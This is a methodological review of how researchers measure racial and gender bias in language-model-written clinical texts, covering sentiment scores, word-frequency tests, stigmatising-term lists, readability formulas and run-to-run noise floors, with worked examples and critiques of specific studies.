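Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2023) had already published a pilot with GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks*. Average polarity was 0.15 for Hispanic White patients and 0.14 for each of the other three groups, and average subjectivity was 0.46 for all four. The 0.01 gap in polarity is small. In an instruction with 30 words from the lexicon, replacing one neutral word with a mildly positive one (polarity 0.3) would produce it.

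The pilot and the later study seem to analyse the same texts, because the pilot's statistics for subjectivity (0.04) and named entities (34.26) are identical to those for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the later study. The pilot is therefore probably not an independent confirmation.

The two studies differ on word frequency. In the pilot, word use varied significantly by race (χ² = 1,348.99, P < .001), although a plot of the ten most common words showed no clear pattern. The 2025 study tested only the ten and fifty most common words and found no racial difference. Any difference in the pilot may have been among rarer words, which the later test left out. But a χ² test is unreliable when many words occur only a few times, so the pilot's result may be an artefact.

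In the pilot, Hanna and colleagues also reported that subjectivity differed by type of insurance (F = 2.41, P = .05), with the highest scores for commercial insurance. They did not swap the insurance type between versions of the same case, so the comparison is between different patients, whose diagnoses could explain the difference.

### What the design could have detected

The study used cases from actual patients, changed a single field in each comparison, and relied on an explicit label, which models rarely miss. With these strengths, it would probably have detected a large and consistent difference in the tone of these instructions.

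The test might have missed a subtler difference in tone. The models received a few fields of data, without the patient's own words or any clinician's description, so they had little to respond to except the diagnosis. The output was also formulaic. In the pilot, the prompt asked for the reason for admission in lay language, personalised instructions, a treatment plan, a prognosis, the urgency of follow-up and general advice on self-care. When every patient gets the same headings in the same order, much of the wording will be the same regardless of race.

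The models may also have been told not to mention race. According to the 2025 abstract, the prompt requested instructions "without explicitly mentioning race or ethnicity", which could mean that it banned the topic or only that the request itself did not bring race up. The part of the prompt quoted in the pilot contains no ban. If the 2025 prompt did contain one, it would have suppressed comments on patients' race, the most visible way for a model to treat them differently, but the advice could still have varied.

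Hanna and colleagues did not examine that advice, so their study tested for wording bias and not for recommendation bias.

Averaging positive and negative sentiment can hide even differences in tone. When McCoy and colleagues applied Pattern to clinicians' notes, they scored positive and negative sentiment separately in case some notes contained a lot of both. In 2,484 discharge notes from a psychiatric unit, those about Hispanic patients had more positive sentiment than those about White patients, by 0.29 standard deviations, and also more negative sentiment, by 0.39. These differences would have largely cancelled out in a single polarity score. The 20,859 discharges from general medical units showed no such difference.

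Hanna and colleagues describe the models as "relatively invariant" to race on these measures, but warn that they could have made a type II error, meaning they missed a difference that exists. They note that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences, that HIV care may not represent other conditions, and that tone, readability and word frequency are only indirect measures of bias.

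They are less careful about the cause. They contrast their results with an earlier finding by Brown and colleagues that an OpenAI model wrote more positively about Asian people than about Black people, and they point to safeguards that developers have added since. But the contrast can't show that the safeguards worked, because the two studies set different tasks. Open-ended writing about a racial group leaves far more room for stereotypes than a discharge form does.

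The tested models are also old. Hanna and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest of the four models, Llama 3, came out in April 2024. All four are several generations behind the models that patients and hospitals use in late 2026, and the researchers expected updates to change the responses.

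## Comparing which words and topics appear

A word-frequency comparison tests each word separately to see whether it appears more often in texts about one group of patients. The results are easier to interpret than a polarity score, which reduces an answer to one number and doesn't show which words produced it. A clinician can judge what it means if a model writes "disabled" more often about men, but can conclude little from a polarity gap of 0.01.

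### Preparing and counting the words

The software usually works through five steps:

1. It splits each text into words, drops the punctuation and converts capitals to lower case.
2. It removes function words, also called stop words, such as "the", "of" and "you".
3. It reduces the remaining words to a base form. A lemmatiser uses a dictionary to turn "requires" and "required" into "require", while a stemmer cuts off endings by rule.
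4. It counts how often each word occurs in each group's texts.
5. It tests every word for a difference between the groups.

Removing function words can destroy evidence. A common stop list reduces both "You can drive" and "You should not drive" to "drive". In *Fightin' Words*, a comparison of US senators' speeches, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) point out that a stop list would delete "her" from a debate about abortion.

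Stemming can merge words that mean different things. The stemmer that Himmelstein and colleagues used on hospital notes turns both "abuser" and "abused" into "abus", so a patient who harmed someone and a patient who was harmed add to the same count. The researchers therefore ran their comparison on full words and repeated it on stems.

### Testing one word

Suppose a model writes discharge instructions for matched men and women, and 10,000 words remain for each group after preparation. The counts for "urgent" in this invented example form a 2×2 table:

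| | "urgent" | All other words | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |
| Women | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

The odds of "urgent" are 30/9,970 for men and 15/9,985 for women. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.00. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 0.69, because it treats the groups symmetrically. If the counts were swapped, the odds ratio would be 0.50, but the log-odds ratio would only change sign, to −0.69.

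A χ² test compares the counts with the 22.5 per group that equal use would produce. For this table, χ² is 5.01 and P is .025. That would be reasonable evidence if "urgent" were the only word tested. But testing 2,000 words at the usual threshold of .05 would flag about 100 by chance, so researchers adjust the P values for the number of words.

### Steadying the rare words

Simple measures of how differently two groups use words can rank uninformative words highly. Monroe and colleagues tried several measures on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's share of each word from the other's, "to" came out as strongly Democratic and "the" as strongly Republican, because very common words vary most in absolute terms. Odds ratios overrate rare words instead. The Republican-to-Democratic odds ratio was 5.4 for a variant of "baby", which is informative, but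 7.4 for "April". Words that only one party used had infinite ratios.

The same thing happens in the invented discharge instructions if "brave" appears four times for men and never for women. Adding 0.5 to every count, a common remedy, makes the ratio finite, but "brave", with four uses, still ranks above "urgent", with 45. Their log-odds ratios are then 2.20 and 0.68.

The solution that Monroe and colleagues recommend for weighing words starts with a prior, an assumption about word use that the data then have to outweigh. In effect, they add the same imaginary text to both groups, and in that text every word occurs at its usual rate:

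$$\hat{\delta}_w = \log\frac{y_w^M + \alpha_w}{n^M + \alpha_0 - y_w^M - \alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^F + \alpha_w}{n^F + \alpha_0 - y_w^F - \alpha_w}$$

- $y_w^M$ and $y_w^F$ are the counts of word $w$ in the texts for men and for women.
- $n^M$ and $n^F$ are the total numbers of words in those texts.
- $\alpha_0$ is the length of the imaginary text, and $\alpha_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in it.

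They then divide the result by its approximate standard error, which is large when the counts are small:

$$z_w = \frac{\hat{\delta}_w}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_w^M + \alpha_w} + \frac{1}{y_w^F + \alpha_w}}}$$

If discharge instructions normally contain "urgent" 2.25 times and "brave" 0.2 times per 1,000 words, a prior of 1,000 words has this effect:

| | "urgent" | "brave" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses for men and women | 30 and 15 | 4 and 0 |
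| Log-odds ratio without a prior | 0.69 | infinite |
| Log-odds ratio with the prior | 0.63 | 3.04 |
| z-score | 2.10 | 1.33 |

A z-score above 1.96 corresponds to P below .05, so only "urgent" is statistically significant. In the list of most Republican words from the Senate speeches, a prior of this kind replaced "the", "you" and "not" with "alive", "infant" and "brutal". But the researcher chooses the size of the prior, and that choice can change the result. With an imaginary text of 10,000 words as the prior, the z-score for "urgent" falls to 1.58 and neither word is significant.

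Studies of model-written text differ in how they handle rare words. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applies the formula to stories by language models, using all the stories together as the background text. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) ranks the adjectives in model-written reference letters by plain odds ratios, so rare words could easily reach the top of its lists. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) adds 1 to each count and compares categories of words, whose counts are rarely close to zero.

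Even with a prior, the formula treats every word as an independent draw. If all four uses of "brave" came from one answer, they would be closer to one observation than to four. A good test therefore also has to account for which case each word came from.

### Adding words up into a theme

Testing words one at a time can miss a difference spread over many words. A model might mention men's pain more often than women's but vary between "pain", "ache", "sore" and "discomfort", using each too rarely for the difference to be statistically significant. A theme list solves this by adding up the counts of all the words on one topic, but the result then depends on which words are on the list.

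A good list of stigmatising terms takes a lot of work to build. Himmelstein and colleagues took theirs from published language guides for diabetes and addiction and from studies of stigma in pain care. They applied Monroe's method to each term and found that "nonadherence", "belligerent", "unwilling" and "drug seeking" were among those with significantly higher odds in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. When they repeated their main analysis with the neutral alternatives that the guides recommend, they found no racial pattern. If the difference had arisen only because notes about Black patients discussed drug use or missed medication more often, the neutral terms should have been more common in those notes too.

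In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) checked their word list against real sentences. They began with 62 terms that might cast doubt on a patient's account and found 33 of them in a public collection of intensive care notes. For each of the 33, three people read 25 randomly chosen passages and judged whether the term expressed the writer's certainty or attributed the information to someone else. They kept the 13 terms that did either in at least 80 per cent of passages.

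At least one of the 13 terms appeared in 71.0 per cent of 54,936 admission notes from three other hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of containing one were 1.21 times as high for notes about Black patients as for notes about White patients. The use of function words did not differ by race, so the gap probably doesn't come from a general difference in how clinicians wrote.

But the 71 per cent consists mostly of routine phrases. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42 per cent of the notes, and "claims" in 0.27 per cent. For nearly 200 years doctors have written that patients "deny" symptoms, and Lee and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the word makes later readers doubt the patient. Beach and colleagues had earlier studied 13 million notes and found doubting language in only 0.82 per cent. The two studies cover different notes, but most of this gap must come from what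 each team counted as doubt. The racial differences the two teams found are much closer to each other, with odds ratios of 1.21 and 1.29. A comparison between groups may therefore be reliable even when the overall rate means little.

There is no standard list of stigmatizing terms. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, compared four published lists that together contain 321 different terms. Only 45 terms were on at least two of the lists, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" were on all four. A general sentiment lexicon of 29,718 words contained fewer than half of the terms on each list, so a sentiment score is a poor substitute for a list of stigmatizing terms.

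Words on a list can also be harmless in context. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched for 251 terms in 66,297 sections of clinical notes that AI tools had drafted from recordings of consultations. They found at least one term in 21.4 per cent of the drafts and in 24.0 per cent of the versions that clinicians had edited and signed. This increase doesn't establish that clinicians added stigma, because many of the matched words can be ordinary clinical terms. "Control", as in "blood pressure control", accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 hits in the drafts. The hits also include "failure", as in heart failure, and "non-alcoholic", as in the name of a liver disease. The study did not compare groups of patients, so it can't show whether the AI tools treat them differently.

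Himmelstein's list has the same problem. It includes "failure", which occurred 25,899 times in the admission notes, but only 1,197 notes counted as containing stigmatising language. If every use of "failure" had counted, those notes would average 22 uses each, so the published 2.5 per cent can hardly include every term on the list.

A word list can flag a neutral description and miss a stigmatising one. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) contrasts a stigmatising description, in which a patient "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search, with a neutral one, in which he "believes he may have fibromyalgia" after his own research. "Believes" is on both Lee's list and the list of 251 terms, while "decided" is not among Lee's 13 terms or the 30 most frequent hits in the AI drafts.

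Word lists that cover only negative or only positive language can also mislead. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatising language in their notes, but also 1.19 times the odds of having language that respects their autonomy or is recommended in guidelines.

### Summaries of 617 care records

Rickman combined theme lists and single-word tests in the most detailed study of this kind on care records. The records were short descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words that did not mention domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. Meta's Llama 3 model then corrected the spelling and wrote a gender-swapped version of each one. After checks that the two versions matched, 617 pairs remained.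 The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, which date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model summarised every version six times, with a different length limit each time, producing 3,702 summaries of men and 3,702 of women.

Rickman read a sample of the portraits and chose four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language, such as "dirty" or "rude". Rickman then used Llama 3 and Gemma to find phrases on each theme in the portraits, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. Both versions of a portrait contain the remaining phrases equally often, so any difference in the summaries comes from the summarising model or from chance.

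| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used significantly more words on the first three themes in its summaries of men, even after adjustment for the number of tests. The gap in physical health is 4.7 per cent, or about one extra word in every five or six summaries. Longer summaries of men probably don't explain the gap, because the counts for subjective language are almost identical. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme. Its counts for physical health are nearly as large as Gemma's, so the test would probably have detected a gap of the same relative size. BART used more subjective language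 for men (6,684 words against 6,323), and T5 showed no significant difference after the adjustment.

### The two-test rule for single words

For single words, Rickman required a significant result in two different tests. One was a χ² test on the total counts, or Fisher's exact test when a count was below five, with adjusted P values. The other was a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts:

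$$\log E(\text{count}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{male} + \text{length limit} + \text{record}$$

$E$ is the expected value, and "male" is 1 for a man's summary and 0 for a woman's. The last two terms give every length limit and every record its own baseline, so the regression compares each record with its swapped version. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, $\beta_1$ is 0.30. Since $e^{0.30}$ is 1.35, the word appeared about 35 per cent more often for men.

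No word in Llama 3's summaries passed both tests. Two did in T5's, 21 in BART's and 34 in Gemma's, including these:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| happy | 272 | 387 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

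The largest gaps come from how the summaries begin. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by saying that the text describes her care needs, but started a man's with the man himself and what he needed. Words such as "require" and "unable" then appear more often for men, while women more often manage "despite" their difficulties. (Rickman's discussion also lists "status" as a word for men, but the published counts are 134 for women and 64 for men.)

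Some of the paired sentences show what this means for a reader:

| Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
| --- | --- |
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| Has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent" |
| "Unable to access the community" | "Able to manage her daily activities" |

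These examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how often it occurs. Gemma summarised every version six times, so its 18 uses of "disabled" for men could come from as few as three records. BART showed the reverse, using the word 18 times for women and never for men. T5 used "gardening" 25 times for men and never for women, probably because it picked a different sentence in a few records. The general pattern in Gemma's summaries is more convincing than any single word, and Rickman notes that it would remain if any one word were removed.

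Rickman could not publish the real records, so he had language models generate roughly 400 artificial ones and repeated the analysis on those. Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health more for men and used "text", "describe" and "emphasise" more for women. Llama 3 again showed no significant differences.

A comparison of only the most common words, like the one by Hanna and colleagues, could have missed much of this. "Disabled" appeared 19 times in Gemma's 7,404 summaries, far too rarely to be one of the most common words.

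### Omitted or invented?

When a diagnosis appears in a man's summary but not in the matching woman's, the model may have left it out for her or made it up for him. A word count can't distinguish these errors, so Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether each term he found was also in the original record. Across all four models, he found 18 invented terms, 11 in summaries of women and seven in summaries of men.

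Rickman sets these 18 against 1,599,264 opportunities, one for every term in every summary. That total makes the rate look too low, since most of the terms were never plausible for most of the people. But even 18 in 29,616 summaries is only about one in 1,600, far too few to explain the differences in Gemma's word counts. Gemma must mostly have been leaving out women's conditions or describing them less specifically.

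The check covers only named diagnoses, so it would not detect other unsupported statements, such as one that a woman is "independent". For reference letters, Wan and colleagues used a broader method, with a second model to test whether each sentence follows from the source. This can detect any kind of invention, but it depends on how accurately the second model classifies the sentences.

### Why the more negative summary may help the patient

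Both sentiment tools in the study, Regard and SiEBERT, rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. A researcher who had used only these tools might have concluded that Gemma was biased against men.

The word counts suggest that Gemma's summaries are more likely to harm women, even though the summaries of women are more positive in tone. The summaries of men probably scored as more negative because they stated the men's needs more fully. Diagnoses and words such as "unable" and "disabled" sound negative, but they also describe why someone needs help. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history and that a woman copes despite her limitations may give the man more support or help him sooner.

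Rickman infers this link from the word counts and did not measure how much each word contributed to the sentiment scores. Bland openings about what "the text describes" could also have made women's summaries seem less negative, while "happy" and "able", which were more common for men, would have made men's summaries seem more positive.

Whether more positive language helps or harms a group depends on what the reader will use the text to decide. In a reference letter, praise helps the applicant, so Wan and colleagues could reasonably treat less positive language about women as a disadvantage. But in a care summary, cheerful wording can hide how much help a person needs.

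Negative wording can also harm the person it describes. In one pair, BART included the statement that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left it out for the man. The statement doesn't describe her needs, and it may make her seem difficult to a care manager. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a professional treats the person, regardless of the statistical result.

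### How far the findings reach

Rickman tested small 2024 versions of Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) because the confidential records had to stay on a secure computer with limited memory. His results are weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 may also depend on the task. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. In his own study, Llama 3 may have had an advantage because it had rewritten all the records beforehand, so it was summarising text partly in its own style.

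All the records came from one London authority and concerned older people, 69 per cent of them white British. They were no more than 500 words long, much shorter than a full care file, which can cover decades. A model has to leave out more of a longer file, so its omissions could differ more between men and women, but Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect length alone to change the gendered wording.

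The study also did not measure the effect on care, since no social worker used the summaries to decide how much help each person should get. In practice, an in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression, though Rickman doubts that it would do so completely.

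## Comparing length and reading difficulty

Two answers can have the same tone and cover the same topics while one is much harder to read. Researchers usually measure the difference with a readability score, a formula based on sentence and word length. These formulas only work if the software can detect where each sentence ends, and a chatbot's bulleted list may contain no full stops.

### The two Flesch formulas

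Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, devised the Reading Ease score. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) worked on formulas for US Navy personnel in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, which is the origin of the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. Both formulas use only two quantities, the average number of words per sentence ($L$) and the average number of syllables per word ($S$):

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015L - 84.6S$$

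$$\text{grade level} = 0.39L + 11.8S - 15.59$$

The first set of coefficients is in the code of textacy, a Python package for text analysis. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) gives the second. A higher reading ease score means an easier text. Most prose scores between 0 and 100, but long enough sentences or words push the score below zero. The grade level is meant to match a year of US schooling, so a grade 8 text should suit a reader of about 13.

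This invented discharge instruction has 18 words, 22 syllables and four sentences: "Rest your leg. Drink plenty of water. Take your tablets with food. Call us if the pain returns." $L$ is 18/4 = 4.5 words per sentence and $S$ is 22/18 = 1.22 syllables per word, which gives a reading ease of 99 and a grade level of 0.6.

The formulas don't measure meaning, so the same words in a random order would get the same scores. They also don't measure whether readers know the words, so "sepsis", with two syllables, counts as easier than "banana", with three.

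Some other formulas check words against a list of familiar ones, and they can rank texts in the opposite order. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical texts that people had simplified with versions by two language models, Mistral and QWen. The models' versions seemed easier to read by Flesch-Kincaid grade, at 11.8 and 11.5 against 12.7 for the human versions. They seemed harder by Dale-Chall, which uses a familiar-word list, at 12.3 and 12.4 against 9.4.

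### 42,000 answers for 84 patient profiles

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) reports the most striking readability gaps between patient groups. The researchers combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups from the US census into 84 patient profiles. Llama 3 8B, a small model, generated 500 patient questions for each profile without being given the profile. The questions covered skin, respiratory, cardiac, mental health and general medical problems. The researchers then added a short description of the patient before each question and had a model answer it, which produced 42,000 answers.

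Each profile had its own questions, so the answers are not counterfactual pairs. But with 14,000 answers for each sex and 6,000 for each ethnic group, random differences between the questions should mostly average out.

Answers to men and women were about equally hard to read, with average reading ease scores of 5.9 for men and 4.8 for women. Answers to intersex patients were longer and harder to read, with an average score of −3.5. The grade levels were 22.5 for men, 22.7 for women and 24.6 for intersex patients.

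Answers for American Indian or Alaska Native patients had the lowest reading ease of any ethnic group in all five medical categories, closely followed by those for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. Those two groups and Black patients also received the longest answers. Answers for White and Asian patients always had the two highest reading ease scores. Mental health answers were the hardest to read, with an average score of −8.7 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

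Kondrup and Imouza conclude that models give some groups more convoluted advice, and that the differences are "greatly amplified" when sex and ethnicity are combined. The largest gaps between combined groups were about twice as large as those between ethnic groups alone, but adding the separate effects of sex and ethnicity could produce gaps that large without any amplification. If being intersex lowered the score by 9 points and being American Indian lowered it by another 9, a patient who was both would score 18 points lower.

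They also report only statistically significant results, which in a sample this large can include trivial differences. The gap of 8 to 9 points for intersex patients isn't trivial if the scores are right, but the scores are suspiciously low for every group.

### Working back to the sentences

The paper doesn't report words per sentence or syllables per word, but two scores and two formulas are enough to recover both. The averages for women are a reading ease of 4.815 and a grade level of 22.68. Putting these into the formulas and moving the constants to one side gives:

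$$1.015L + 84.6S = 206.835 - 4.815 = 202.02$$

$$0.39L + 11.8S = 22.68 + 15.59 = 38.27$$

Multiplying the second equation by 84.6/11.8, or about 7.17, gives both equations the same $S$ term:

$$2.796L + 84.6S = 274.38$$

Subtracting the first equation leaves $1.781L = 72.36$, so $L$ is 40.6 words per sentence. Putting that back into the first equation gives $S$ as 1.90 syllables per word. For intersex patients, the right-hand sides are 210.365 and 40.23, which give 43.8 words per sentence and 1.96 syllables per word.

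This is valid for averages because both formulas only multiply $L$ and $S$ by constants and add them up. The results are therefore the averages of $L$ and $S$ across all the answers, if the scoring software used the standard formulas. Kondrup and Imouza don't name the software.

The same calculation works for other medical texts. *Enhancing Patient Education with AI* scored eye-care leaflets written by a Llama model, and *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) scored ChatGPT's answers about psychiatry. The discharge instructions in *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) come from real hospital records.

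| Text | Reading ease | Grade level | Implied words per sentence | Implied syllables per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. Bias, intersex patients | −3.5 | 24.6 | 43.8 | 1.96 |
| Dr. Bias, women | 4.8 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 1.90 |
| Dr. Bias, men | 5.9 | 22.5 | 40.6 | 1.89 |
| Eye-care leaflets by Llama | 35.8 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 1.73 |
| Psychiatry answers by ChatGPT | 60.5 | 8.8 | 16.0 | 1.54 |
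| Real discharge instructions | 61.8 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 1.54 |

An average of 41 words per sentence would be extremely unusual for a chatbot. Barone and colleagues found medical answers from GPT-5 and Claude much more complex than physicians' answers, but even those chatbot answers reached a grade level of only about 17.

### Lists without full stops

One possible explanation is that the software counted whole lists as single sentences. Chatbots often answer medical questions with bullet points, many of which don't end in a full stop. NLTK, a widely used Python package for language processing, treats text without end punctuation as one sentence, according to a comment in test code on SemanticDiff, a site for comparing versions of code.

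If the invented discharge instruction were a bulleted list without full stops, the software would count it as one sentence of 18 words. The reading ease would fall from 99 to 85, and the grade level would rise from 0.6 to 5.9. For a list four times as long, with equally short words, the reading ease would be 30 and the grade level 27. A child could read that list, but its grade level would be higher than that of any text in the table.

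A few such answers would be enough to produce the averages in *Dr. Bias*. Suppose that 91 per cent of the answers to women had ordinary sentences of 15 words, and the other 9 per cent were 300-word lists that the software counted as one sentence. The average would then be 40.7 words per sentence. If 10 per cent of the answers to intersex patients were such lists, their average would be 43.5. A difference of one percentage point in how often answers were unpunctuated lists could therefore explain nearly all of the gap in sentence length.

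If the true average for the answers to women were 15 words per sentence, with the same 1.90 syllables per word, their reading ease would be 31 and their grade level 12.7. These scores would be close to those of the eye-care leaflets and therefore unremarkable.

However, lists can't explain the whole gap. Reading ease differs by 8 points between the answers for women and those for intersex patients. About 3 of those points come from longer sentences and about 5 from longer words.

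### Long group labels

The longer words could come partly from the answers repeating the patient's description. These are the census labels that Kondrup and Imouza used:

| Label | Words | Syllables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 5 | 13 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 5 | 12 |
| White or European American | 4 | 10 |
| Black or African American | 4 | 9 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 5 | 9 |
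| Hispanic or Latino | 3 | 7 |
| Asian | 1 | 2 |

The two groups whose answers have the lowest reading ease also have the two longest labels. In a text that otherwise averages 1.90 syllables per word, using "American Indian or Alaska Native" once every 100 words would lower the reading ease by about 3 points. Using "Asian" as often would lower it by less than 0.1 points.

The White label doesn't fit this pattern. It is the third longest, yet answers to White patients were among the easiest to read. The model may have shortened the label to "White" or mentioned race less often for these patients, but that is a guess.

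The label for intersex patients may explain the longer words in their answers, depending on the phrase the model used. "Intersex" would have to appear five or six times per 100 words to account for the difference, which seems unlikely. "Intersex individual" has eight syllables in two words, so one or two uses per 100 words would be enough. The answers may also have used longer words because they discussed hormones or specialist care, and some of that extra content could be medically justified.

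The paper doesn't rule out either explanation, and neither is proven. Kondrup and Imouza have published their code, so other researchers could generate the answers again and check in four steps:

1. Replace every group label with the same neutral word, such as "patient". Deleting the labels would leave broken sentences.
2. Remove the bullets and other list formatting, and end every item with a full stop.
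3. Score the answers again, and report words per sentence and syllables per word as well as the final scores.
4. Compare medians as well as averages, since a few 300-word "sentences" can move an average a long way but barely affect a median.

If the gap remains after all these steps, the model does write harder text for some groups. If it disappears after the second step, some groups may still get lists more often than others, but a list can make instructions easier to follow.

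### Studies that found no gap

Other researchers have found little difference in readability by race or sex. Hanna and colleagues found none by race in their HIV discharge instructions. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 explain a diagnosis to patients with 156 combinations of age, sex, education, geographical group and illness. Five readability formulas showed only slight and inconsistent differences between men and women, and between European, African and Asian patients.

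These results don't contradict *Dr. Bias* directly. Kondrup and Imouza also found almost no difference between men and women, and neither of the other teams included intersex or Indigenous patients. But Yao and colleagues asked for "a short continuous speech", which leaves little room for lists, and the answers mostly scored between grade levels 9 and 13. Those scores would be expected if lists had inflated the ones in *Dr. Bias*, although the models were different too.

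Reading difficulty did vary with education. Claude's average grade level was 6.8 for patients with a high school diploma or less and 12.1 for those with a medical degree, while GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Adapting vocabulary to a patient's education can be justified, but even the lowest of these averages was above the sixth-grade limit that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials.

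### Shorter is not always easier

Length is even harder to interpret than reading ease. A longer answer may be padded, or it may include a warning that the shorter one leaves out. *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how much models' answers vary, combines length, reading ease and grade level into one readability score that rewards shorter texts. An answer could therefore score higher by leaving out advice on when to call an ambulance. The grade component is zero for any text at or above grade 12, so it would be zero for every group in *Dr. Bias*.

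Explaining a difficult word usually makes a text longer. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini model simplified a passage about a lung condition. The new version was longer, partly because it described emphysema as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs". The share of readers who correctly answered a question about the passage rose by 38 percentage points.

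### Measuring what readers understand

That passage was one of 31 in a randomised study of 4,563 people. Participants read either original or simplified texts and answered multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3 to 48.2 per cent overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. While developing the system, Guidroz and colleagues found that changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score correlated only to a limited extent with people's ratings of how easy a text was.

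Comprehension can change even when the readability score barely does. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite an invented Italian discharge letter in plainer language. Among 341 adults, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for the new letter and 2 for the original. But the new letter scored 48.6 on Gulpease, a readability formula for Italian, and the original scored 49.9, which makes the new one very slightly harder to read by that measure.

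The study used a single case, assigned people to letters by whether their age was odd or even, and lost about a quarter of the participants before they finished the questions. Despite these weaknesses, a test that relied on Gulpease would have missed a large difference in what people understood.

A real difference in reading difficulty would harm patients most when the text is near the limit of what they can read, gives them instructions, and comes without a clinician to explain it. Two extra grade levels probably matter more at grade 6 than at grade 22, where few patients could follow either version.

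In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) gave 48 trained patient actors a standard German discharge letter and a plainer version by GPT-4, in random order. The actors fully reported 66.9 per cent of the key points about medication after reading the plainer letter, compared with 50.8 per cent after the standard one. For advice on lifestyle and managing the disease, the figures were 42.6 and 39.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a model gave one group of patients harder letters, those patients would be more likely to miss a change in their medication.

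None of these three studies compared texts that a model had written for different demographic groups. Researchers could do this by removing the group labels from the answers in *Dr. Bias*, assigning the answers to readers at random and asking each reader what the patient should do next.

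## Telling a group difference from chance

Scores for tone, word use and reading difficulty nearly always differ a little between two groups of patients, because a model rarely writes the same text twice. Before calling a difference bias, a researcher has to show that it is larger than random variation would produce. The method depends on whether the output is a decision, such as whether to refer the patient, or a score, such as polarity.

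### The noise floor

For decisions, the simplest check is to run the same prompt again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps from triage to follow-up. It ran 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, including whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid. Ten runs of a case give 45 pairs to compare, which makes 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases and six decisions. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 per cent.

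The noise floor was 2.2 per cent for the decision to move the patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for the decision to advise caution with controlled drugs. The second figure may be high partly because the prompt gave no criteria for caution. Most of the instability came from a few borderline cases, and the answer was the same in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

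Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floors, so size did not predict the floor. Researchers therefore have to measure the floor of the system they are testing.

If the first agent changed 9 per cent of its decisions when the patient's race changed, that would be no evidence of racial bias. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks alarming until one learns that re-running the original description changed 5. (They had accidentally reworded one of the original prompts, which may have affected both counts.)

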